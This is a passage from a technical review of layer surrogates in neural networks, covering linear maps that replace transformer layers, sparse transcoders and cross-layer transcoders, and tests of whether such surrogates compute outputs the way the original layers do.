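| Transformer layer | Squared error | 41.6% |
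| Feed-forward network | Squared error | 42.3% |

Shopkhoev and colleagues claim that their linear map beats all rival methods on average, including those that retrain the model. But their comparison includes Chen's transformer layer and omits the feed-forward network, which scores higher. They also attribute the 40.9% to a method with retraining, but its ten scores are identical to those Chen and colleagues report for deletion without training. Still, the linear map comes close to the trained networks without any recovery training.

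Benchmark accuracy can be a poor measure of the damage. Deleting a quarter of Llama 3 8B Instruct lowered average accuracy on another set of benchmarks from 70% to 58%, but raised perplexity on LAMBADA from 3.1 to 2,217. The linear maps raised accuracy only to 63%, but lowered perplexity to 20.2 with the squared-error objective and 15.9 with cosine similarity.

Perplexity was lower with cosine similarity, which is further evidence that squared error is the wrong target for this purpose. A plausible reason is that a few tokens with very large activations can dominate squared error but not cosine similarity. But Shopkhoev and colleagues solved the squared-error problem exactly and used gradient descent for cosine similarity, so the training procedure could also have contributed to the difference.

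The choice of text used for fitting also had a large effect. With the squared-error objective, ordinary web text gave 56% accuracy and a perplexity of 26.7, while a dataset of instructions and answers gave 62% and 21.2. Answers written by the original model gave the lowest perplexity, 13.6, but slightly lower accuracy than the instruction dataset, at 61%. Shopkhoev and colleagues acknowledge that linear maps alone aren't enough when much more of the model is removed. Average accuracy was 64.6% with an eighth of the model removed, 51% with three-eighths and 38.6% with half.

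Results on images confirm that the value of a linear map depends on the layer it replaces. In *TOAST*, Cannistraci and colleagues fitted linear maps on just 500 images. With a map in place of its last layer, a model called DeiT-S scored 73.8% on ImageNet, almost the same as the original. It scored 73.7% when the layer's input was simply copied to its output, so the result mainly shows that classification hardly needs this layer. In DINO-B, replacing the seventh layer with a linear map lowered accuracy only from 74.5% to 73.0%, whereas copying lowered it to 28.8%. The linear map therefore reproduces most of the effect of a layer that the model needs.

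Cannistraci and colleagues also tried small nonlinear networks and found that they rarely beat the linear maps. When they replaced six layers of the larger ViT-L, the linear map scored 66.9%, a nonlinear network 57.6%, and the same kind of network with a skip connection 65.0%. But they trained the networks for only 300 steps, and Whipp's linear map was still far from its best after 3,000 steps of gradient descent, so this is weak evidence that nonlinearity doesn't help.

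### Squared error or final predictions?

Training the surrogate on the model's final loss would automatically account for the gradient and curvature. But each training step would have to run the later layers and send gradients back through them, even if their weights stay frozen. Training with squared error requires only the recorded activations, so the large model doesn't have to be in memory while the surrogate trains.

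Chen and colleagues tried the two objectives in sequence. They first trained each surrogate for 20 passes over the data with squared error, then for one more pass on next-token prediction, keeping the original weights frozen:

| Surrogate in Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, squared error only | Accuracy, with prediction training | Stability, squared error only | Stability, with prediction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
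| Feed-forward network | 45.8% | 46.3% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| SwiGLU network | 44.2% | 45.5% | 83.3% | 84.7% |
| Transformer layer | 45.2% | 46.7% | 82.7% | 85.7% |

The feed-forward and SwiGLU networks had stopped improving on squared error by the tenth pass, so their gains probably come from the change of objective rather than the extra training. The transformer layer was still improving, so part of its larger gain might have come from further training with either objective. Accuracy improved for every network except a half-width feed-forward network, which fell from 46.0% to 45.8% but became more stable.

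Prediction training alone was less effective. When Chen and colleagues deleted the layers and trained small additions to the remaining weights on ten times as much text, accuracy was 44.5%. This method had no surrogate for the missing layers, so it doesn't directly compare the two objectives, but the result suggests that training with squared error is a good starting point. More prediction training can repair some of the worst damage. With 5.49 million text samples, the transformer-layer surrogate scored 10.6% on GSM8K instead of 2%, though this took about 100 times as much computation.

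In *TOAST*, training the whole network on the image labels recovered far more accuracy than training only the classifier. When one linear map replaced four consecutive layers of DINO-B, accuracy on the 100-category photographs was 62.3% with a new classifier and 89.5% after full training. As in Whipp's control, the right comparison is the original model after the same full training, which reached 92.9%. Full training changes all the remaining layers, so the recovery doesn't show that the linear map became a better imitation of the four layers it replaced.

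A similar problem arises when only the surrogate is trained on next-token prediction. The gradient term lets it lower the loss by learning something about the text that the original layer never captured. Training the surrogate to match the original model's next-token probabilities avoids rewarding such improvements, because the KL divergence is lowest when the predictions are unchanged. This objective still gives more weight to errors that have a larger effect on the later layers, so it's better when the goal is both a faithful replacement and an intact model.

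## What do wide, sparse surrogates add?

Wide, sparse surrogates make a feed-forward sublayer easier to interpret. On each token, a few dozen of their hidden units reproduce most of the sublayer's output, and people can often tell what those units respond to. These surrogates usually have more parameters than the sublayer they imitate. Replacing a single sublayer with a surrogate can have little effect on the model's predictions, but replacing every sublayer at once changes many of them.

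### Why a small surrogate can be hard to read

A surrogate with few parameters can still be hard to understand. In a linear map for one of GPT-2's feed-forward sublayers, every output coordinate depends on all 768 input coordinates, and no single parameter has an obvious meaning. Adding a small hidden layer may not help, because hidden units in language models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that the same unit responds in several unrelated contexts. A common explanation, given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has hidden units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A surrogate with fewer hidden units than the sublayer has even less room to keep the concepts apart.

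A transcoder has far more hidden units, called features, and only a few are active on any token. Researchers hope that a rarely active feature can specialise in one recognisable pattern.

### How a transcoder works

The first detailed study of transcoders came from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. In their design, each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input $x$, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its response:

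$$z_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad g(x) = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $b_i$ and $c$ are biases. Training minimises the average of

$$\|f(x) - g(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $f$ is the frozen sublayer. Without the second term, this would be an ordinary ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer. The second term penalises activity, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate fit.

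The penalty also distorts the features that stay active. Suppose a single feature has a decoder vector of length 1 and an ideal response of $a$. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ over $z \ge 0$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$ when $a$ is above $\lambda/2$, so the active response is too small by $\lambda/2$. When $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the feature stays off.

The top-k method avoids this. It keeps the $k$ largest responses, sets the rest to zero and trains on squared error alone. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly, but every token gets the same number, even if fewer would be enough.

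At Google, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, let the number vary. Each of their features has a learned threshold and passes its response on unchanged when it exceeds the threshold. If $L$ features are active and the target is $L^*$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L^*}\,(L - L^*)^2$$

A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves $L$ unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and the thresholds are trained with an approximate gradient. A few of the surrogates are then fine-tuned on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence.

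### What gets compressed?

The Gemma Scope 2 collection includes transcoders with 262,144 features for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists one of them for layer 26. The model has 34 layers, a width of 2,560 and a feed-forward hidden width of 10,240. These dimensions are consistent with the 3,209 million non-embedding parameters listed in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The table leaves out biases and assumes the software skips the decoder vectors of inactive features.

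| | Original sublayer | Transcoder with 16,384 features | Transcoder with 262,144 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 79 million | 84 million | 1,342 million |
| Hidden units active on a token | nearly all of 10,240 | 50 | 50 |
| Multiplications per token | 79 million | 42 million | 671 million |

The wide transcoder is 17 times as large as the sublayer, and a full set for all 34 layers would have about 46 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model. The wide transcoder also needs more computation than the sublayer, because its encoder must calculate all 262,144 responses to find the few that are active. The narrower version is about as large as the sublayer and could need less computation.

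Wide, sparse surrogates shorten only the description of each token. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for the collection, generally recommends versions with 30 to 60 active features. Identifying 50 features out of 262,144 takes about 690 bits, and recording each one's strength in 8 bits takes another 400. At the same precision, the sublayer's 10,240 hidden units would take about 82,000 bits and its output vector about 20,000. The transcoder's description is about 75 times shorter than a list of the hidden units' values and 19 times shorter than the output. But it only approximates the output, and decoding it requires the transcoder's 1.3 billion parameters.

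This is a reasonable tradeoff for a researcher, who can look at 50 features on a token but not at 10,240 hidden units. Other groups work at similar widths. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies Qwen-3 models using transcoders with 163,840 features each.

### Are the features accurate and readable?

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for the smallest GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B on 60 million tokens of web text. Each transcoder had 32 times as many features as the model's width, or 24,576 features for GPT-2. They compared the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which have the same form but take the sublayer's output as input and reconstruct it.

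In a replacement test on 3.2 million tokens, the transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders with similar numbers of active features, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison may slightly favour the transcoders, because they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used the same rate for the autoencoders.

They also tested whether people could interpret the features. They took 50 random features from a transcoder for one sublayer of Pythia-410M and 50 from an autoencoder for the same sublayer's input. The two networks were closely matched. The model's loss was 3.35 nats with the transcoder in place and 3.36 nats with the autoencoder, with averages of 44 and 48 active features, respectively. Raters looked at the passages that activated each feature most strongly, without knowing which network the feature came from.

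| Rating | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| – of these, responding to a particular token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The difference between 41 and 38 could easily be chance. The difference in single-token features is larger and matters more, because a feature that only detects a particular word reveals little that the text doesn't already show. Without those features, the transcoder has 35 interpretable features and the autoencoder has 22. But the test covers only the strongest activations, and a feature that follows a clear pattern there can follow a less clear one when it is weakly active.

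*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with autoencoders in a model built so that every feed-forward output is a combination of a few vectors from a fixed list. The transcoder did better on every metric, under several ways of enforcing sparsity and with three random seeds for each. Yet the autoencoder's task seems easier, since its input is the vector it must reconstruct, and it could in principle learn the exact list. The paper interprets the transcoder's advantage as a real difference between reconstructing a vector and approximating the computation that produced it.

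### Reading connections from the weights

Transcoders also let researchers calculate how features in different layers affect one another. Suppose feature $i$ in an early layer has response $z_i$. It adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, and the stream carries this vector forward. A feature $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector $e'_j$, so the contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

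$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e'_j)$$

The response $z_i$ changes from text to text, but the product in brackets depends only on the weights. If the product is 0.5 and feature $i$ has a response of 3, feature $i$ contributes 1.5 to feature $j$'s input. If feature $i$ is inactive on another text, it contributes nothing, but the connection is still 0.5.

The formula covers only the direct path along the stream, and it treats normalisation as multiplication by a measured constant. For paths through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed and insert the matrix that the head applies to the vectors it reads. They don't explain why the head attends where it does.

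Calculating this product is useful because the surrogate's features are sparse and specialised. One could calculate the same product for two hidden units of GPT-2's own feed-forward sublayers, but the result would mean little if both units were polysemantic, and thousands of other units would also contribute.

Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by each token's embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames.

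Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what nine features in GPT-2's ninth layer respond to from such calculations alone, without looking at the text that activated the features. They traced one feature back to earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets, and correctly guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. They counted five guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One success was a guess that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they guessed that a feature responded to biology as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics.

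They also used a transcoder to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They kept only the most variable features in the eleventh layer's transcoder, and did the same with the sublayer's own hidden units. When they kept fewer than 24, the features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of hidden units. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder didn't match the original model.

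Some details disappear when transcoders replace several sublayers. One feature in the ninth layer responds to "caught" as a participle. In the original model, its response was 19.97 for "He was caught" and 0.81 for "He caught the ball". With transcoders in all the earlier layers, the responses were 16.45 and 9.00, so the feature still detected the word but lost most of the grammatical distinction.

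### Adding a linear path

With $k$ active features, a small change in the input can move a transcoder's output in at most $k$ directions, while the sublayer itself can usually respond in many more. Whipp's linear map for Pythia-160m's first sublayer, for example, needed 376. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, remove this limit by adding a linear map that is active on every token:

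$$g(x) = c + \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} z_i\, d_i + x\,W_{\text{skip}}$$

A skip transcoder adds a matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$, which can reproduce the linear part of the sublayer and leave the rest to the sparse features. At width 768, this matrix has about 0.6 million parameters, compared with 50 million for 32,768 features.

Paulo and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, over 100 times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues, and measured the rise in the model's prediction loss after replacement:

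| Model | Features | Active features | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

If the original loss is 3.2 nats, a 0.73% rise in loss increases perplexity by about 2.4%. The skip transcoder did best in every row of the table. But the table includes plain transcoders only for Pythia-160M, where they did worse than autoencoders, contrary to what Dunefsky and colleagues found. The plain transcoder also did worse with 64 active features than with 32, although the extra features should have helped. Its training may have gone badly, so the table may overstate how much the linear path adds.

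To score readability, Paulo and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature from examples. The same model then used the description to judge whether the feature was active in other passages, half of which activated it. In Pythia-160M with 32 active features, it was correct 80.9% of the time for the skip transcoder, 78.7% for the plain transcoder and 70.2% for the autoencoder. The descriptions also worked better for the transcoders when features were only weakly active.

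These scores leave out the linear path, which is as dense as any other linear surrogate. In Pythia-160m's last sublayer, where Whipp's linear map explained 99% of the variance, a skip transcoder could send most of the output through $W_{\text{skip}}$ and still get a high readability score for features that contribute very little. Reporting how much of the output comes from each path would help.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses skip transcoders whose features are either on or off. A feature's description then only needs to specify when the feature is active, not how strongly. But an on/off feature can't adjust the size of its contribution, so the transcoder probably needs more active features to fit the output equally well.

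### Features that write to several layers

If several consecutive sublayers strengthen the same signal, separate transcoders may learn nearly the same feature again in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature for all of them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's feed-forward sublayer and every later one. If $a^{m}$ holds the responses of the features that read at layer $m$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

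$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{m \le \ell} a^{m}\, W^{m \to \ell}$$

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built surrogates for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They trained all of a surrogate's layers together to minimise the sum of the layers' squared errors and a sparsity penalty. Their largest surrogate for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and left about 11.5% of the output unexplained, by their normalised error. For Haiku, a surrogate with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, left 21.7% unexplained.

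They then replaced every feed-forward sublayer in the research model at once, keeping the original attention. The test used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, and the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of them. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Still, the result shows how errors accumulate across the model's 17 feed-forward sublayers. If each replacement independently had a 96% chance of preserving the top prediction, all 17 together would preserve it about half the time.

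With the same number of features, cross-layer transcoders agreed with the original model more often than separate transcoders for each layer did, and they were more accurate at a given level of sparsity. However, a cross-layer feature needs a decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so the average feature in a deep model has about half as many decoder vectors as there are layers. Ameisen and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders are still as good or better, depending on the metric, when both kinds use the same amount of training compute. They estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours.

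Cross-layer features also shorten the explanation of a prediction. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter explanation can misrepresent the model. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows this with a toy network, where the cross-layer transcoder represents a multi-step computation as several one-step ones.

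To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back and fix the attention weights, as *DifFRACT* does for images. This guarantees that the surrogate matches the original model on that prompt, so the 50% figure is a better measure of how much the features capture on their own.

### Replacing features with written descriptions

If a description fully captured when a feature is active, someone could use it to predict the feature's response. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, using the feed-forward sublayer in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active on each token, and had a language model write a one-sentence description of each feature.

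Paulo and Belrose then replaced the encoder with Llama 3 8B. Given each feature's description and the text, Llama predicted how active the feature should be on the last token, on a scale from zero to ten. Its predictions were far too high, so they rescaled them to match each feature's usual distribution of responses. They kept the 32 largest and passed them to the original decoder. Testing 10,000 prompts took about 327 million predictions.

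They compared the resulting loss with that of earlier versions of Pythia-160M, saved during its training:

| Version of the sixth feed-forward sublayer | Model's loss is similar to that of a version trained on |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real features | 25% of the data |
| All features predicted from descriptions | 10–15% of the data |
| Output set to zero | about the same as with descriptions |

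These equivalents are rough, because the loss of the saved versions didn't fall steadily on the test prompts. Discouragingly, a system that ignored the descriptions and declared every feature inactive would have done almost as well. Replacing a random selection of features with predictions raised the loss more than setting part of the transcoder to zero. Without rescaling, the loss was close to that of a barely trained model. When Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions using the real distribution of responses, the loss was lower than with zeroing, but rescaling gives the predictor information that the descriptions don't contain.

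Paulo and Belrose blame descriptions too vague to rule out the contexts in which a feature is inactive. On average, the predictor correctly identified an inactive feature about 80% of the time. Because 32,736 features are inactive on each token, a 20% error rate produces about 6,500 false alarms, while only 32 features are active. The readability scores don't reveal this problem because half of their test passages activate the feature, whereas in real text the average feature is active on about one token in a thousand. To produce no more than 32 false alarms per token, the predictor would have to recognise inactive features 99.9% of the time.

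## Does a surrogate compute its answer the way the layer does?

A surrogate can closely match a layer's recorded outputs and still compute them differently. The recordings cover only the inputs that ordinary text produces, and many functions can fit the same recordings. In the later layers of several recent models, about half of transcoder activity comes from features that closely match single hidden units of the original sublayer. It is unclear how many of the other features correspond to anything the sublayer computes.

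### What recordings leave open

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns $x_1$. In the recorded text the two numbers are always equal. Three possible surrogates are

$$g_1(x) = x_1, \qquad g_2(x) = x_2, \qquad g_3(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$$

All three surrogates have an R² of 1, on the training data and on any held-out text of the same kind. If we set $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the layer returns 1, while the surrogates return 1, 0 and 0.5. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help us choose between them. A ridge penalty would select $g_3$ because its squared weights have the smallest sum, but that has nothing to do with how the layer works.

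The same thing happens with real linear surrogates. If $W$ fits the recorded inputs and the matrix $N$ maps all of them to zero, $W + N$ fits equally well. Real activations rarely have directions with exactly zero variance, but they vary so little in some directions that large errors in the corresponding weights would barely change R².

We can settle this kind of question by choosing the input, because a frozen layer accepts any vector, including ones that no text would produce. Feeding the layer $(1, 0)$ rules out $g_2$ and $g_3$.

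Chosen inputs can't help when two functions agree everywhere. The absolute value of a number, for example, has two simple implementations:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$$

Two networks can both compute the absolute value of x but do it differently. The first uses two hidden units to compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The second uses one hidden unit and a linear path to compute 2ReLU(x) − x. Their outputs are identical, so we have to intervene inside the networks to tell them apart. For inputs of 3 and −3, the first network gives 3 and 0 when its second hidden unit is switched off, while the second network gives −3 and 3 when its only hidden unit is switched off.

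*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification, in which many predictive models fit the same data, from overdetermination, in which a network has several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Overdetermination can make interventions misleading too, because removing one pathway may change nothing if another compensates. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed reduces underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions.

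Comparing Jacobians is a useful intermediate test. In the example with two equal coordinates, the layer's Jacobian is $(1, 0)$ and that of $g_3$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so their cosine similarity is 0.71. For $g_2$, the cosine similarity with the layer is zero. The comparison detects these differences even at the recorded inputs, where all the outputs agree. It can't distinguish the two versions of $|x|$, which have the same slope everywhere except at zero.

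### Two toy models with known mechanisms

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example in which a transcoder reproduces a function through the wrong mechanism. Olah, who works at Anthropic, describes the note as very preliminary.

The target function returns the absolute value of each input coordinate. With random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly the expected features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Olah then made 5% of the data a single input, $p$, whose first three coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0. With this data, the transcoder learned a feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and writes all of $p$ to the output, although the target function does nothing special with $p$.

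The surrogate memorises $p$ because of the sparsity penalty. The expected solution needs three active features to process $p$, but a memorised copy needs only one. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of $p$'s frequency and the penalty's strength.

The Jacobian reveals the memorised feature. Increasing $x_1$ near $p$ raises only the first output of the target function, but in the transcoder it makes the memorised feature more active, which raises all three outputs. On these three coordinates, the true Jacobian is the identity matrix and the transcoder's is a multiple of the all-ones matrix. Their cosine similarity is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3) \approx 0.58$, even if the transcoder's output at $p$ is exactly right.

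Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. Calculating them in full would be very expensive for a large layer, but a random vector $v$ with independent coordinates of mean zero and variance one gives the same result on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_v \big\| J_f v - J_g v \big\|^2 = \| J_f - J_g \|_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the transcoder's Jacobian and those of the layer's. In this example it removed the memorised feature, though some other features stayed slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder could lower the penalty without imitating the layer's computation more closely, by adding features with large weights that are barely active. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models. If a layer spreads one feature over ten hidden units, its Jacobian will include small responses related to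 the other features those units represent, and a perfect match would reproduce them.

A transcoder for a single sublayer has limited room to diverge from the sublayer's computation, because it must predict the correct output after one step. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since its early features can write directly to the outputs of later sublayers.

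Lange and colleagues show the consequence in *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a report on a one-week project that they later presented at the ICML conference as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four hidden units:

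$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer adds these four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again. The result is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. Separate transcoders for each layer were just as accurate and kept the computation in two steps.

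Testing new inputs might not reveal the difference. A single unit can detect one of the four combinations with $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$. Four such units reproduce the final answer on the 16 training inputs and on all other inputs between −1 and 1. Outside that range they can disagree with the original, which returns 1 for $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, while the four units return 0. An intervention is more informative. If we stop the first layer's output from reaching the second, the original can't compute the answer, but the four units are unaffected because they compute it in one step.

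Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty, which increases little when an already active early feature writes to more layers. In the usual form of the penalty, a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers adds only twice as much as one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features would add four times as much.

Their evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2, their cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, they studied how the model predicts the word "sell" in a standard software licence. Separate transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them made the model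 predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features and suggested pure memorisation. Lange and colleagues point out that the cross-layer version could still be right, because nobody knows how Gemma completes the sentence.

### Comparing transcoder features with the layer's own neurons

Researchers can compare a surrogate with the hidden units, often called neurons, of a feed-forward sublayer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

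All these models use gated sublayers, so each neuron has two input vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. With $s = x \cdot w_{\text{gate}}$ and $t = x \cdot w_{\text{up}}$, its activation is $\phi(s)\,t$. When $s$ is large, $\phi(s) \approx s$, and the activation changes fastest in the direction

$$t\, w_{\text{gate}} + s\, w_{\text{up}}$$

If $s$ and $t$ have similar sizes, this is roughly the direction of $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $t$ is positive and $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $t$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

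They define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder vector is close to one of these two directions and whose decoder vector is close to the same neuron's output vector. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 such directions per sublayer, in a space of 2,560 dimensions. A random vector's closest match among them would have a cosine similarity below 0.1, so these similarities aren't due to chance.

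Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active much more often than other features. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, two-thirds of the way through the model, they account for 8.9% of the features and 64% of the activity. Under the stricter threshold, their share of the activity, averaged over the second half of each model, ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders. They are typically active on about a third as many tokens as the neurons they match, so a neuron feature usually covers only some of the inputs that activate the neuron.

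The Jacobian comparison suggests that these features account for most of the match between transcoder and sublayer. A transcoder's Jacobian at a given token is the sum of $d_i e_i^\top$ over its active features, where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured its cosine similarity with the true Jacobian, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. For the twenty-third sublayer of Gemma 3 4B (their layer 22), the results were:

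| Features included | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|
| All active features | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other features | about 0.05 |

A cosine of 0.3 is low. If we change the input slightly in a random direction, the transcoder's Jacobian predicts only $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the squared change in the sublayer's output, even after the best rescaling. For the remaining features, it predicts 0.25%. But real inputs hardly vary in many of these random directions, and training does little to make the transcoder match the sublayer there. The maximum possible score is also below 1, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond in at most 50 directions. When the sublayer was limited to the same number of its most active neurons, the alignment rose by 0.1 to 0.2 in the later layers of the Gemma 3 models.

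Neuron features align well partly because of how they are defined. The sublayer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, so a feature with a neuron's input and output directions will match one of these terms whenever that neuron is active. The low score of the other features is more informative. A feature that represented a combination of several neurons should also improve the alignment, but the other features together contribute almost nothing.

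### Does the same transcoder emerge twice?

If a feature reflects something in the sublayer, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should usually learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of top-k transcoders, each with 64 active features per token, on the same Gemma sublayer. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched it with cosine similarity above 0.7.

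| Features in the dictionary | Stable features | Neuron features | Both | Share of activity from stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 30% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 14% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger increased the number of stable features only a little more than twofold. In the largest dictionary, about 98% of the features didn't reappear, and these produced 86% of the activity. About half to three-quarters of the stable features were neuron features.

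Incomplete training explains some of this instability. In a similar top-k transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of non-neuron features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, while those of neuron features had become almost unrelated to theirs. If many features keep part of their random starting direction, two runs will learn different features even if longer training would have brought them closer.

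Another experiment shows more directly that the training objective doesn't determine the features, since two transcoders with very different features can reproduce the sublayer equally well. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors near neuron directions, the transcoder reached the same loss faster than it did from a random start. With this start, 92% of features had an encoder cosine above 0.5 with some neuron, compared with 11% for the random start.

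The type of transcoder also makes a large difference. A dictionary of 262,000 features with learned activation thresholds, as in Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, had about 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 features reappeared without matching any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which are the strongest evidence that features other than neuron features aren't all accidents of training. But stability doesn't prove that a feature is part of the sublayer's mechanism. Two transcoders trained on the same data with the same sparsity penalty could both learn a feature the sublayer doesn't use, just as two copies of Olah's toy transcoder would presumably both memorise $p$.

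### Could pruned neurons do the same job?

One can also build a sparse surrogate from the sublayer's own neurons, by keeping only the most active ones on each token and setting the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this initially gave a larger squared error than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the pruned sublayer's output. The corrected model had a lower KL divergence from the original than models with transcoders did, and this held across several model families. But the corrected neurons reconstructed the sublayer's output much less accurately than the transcoders did.

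They conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but they trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, while most transcoders are trained only on squared error and sparsity. A fairer comparison would add the same correction to the transcoders and train it the same way.

Transcoders do have some useful features that single neurons lack. The paper tests 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, the researchers found the single feature or neuron in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. It did in 75.6% of cases for a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder and in none for Gemma 3 4B's neurons. The advantage depends heavily on the training method, since the figure was only 2.6% for an ordinary top-k transcoder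 for Qwen 3 4B.

A classifier with access to eight of the neurons could detect the pairs almost perfectly, so the neurons do contain the information. The transcoder may therefore have a single feature for something the sublayer represents with several neurons.

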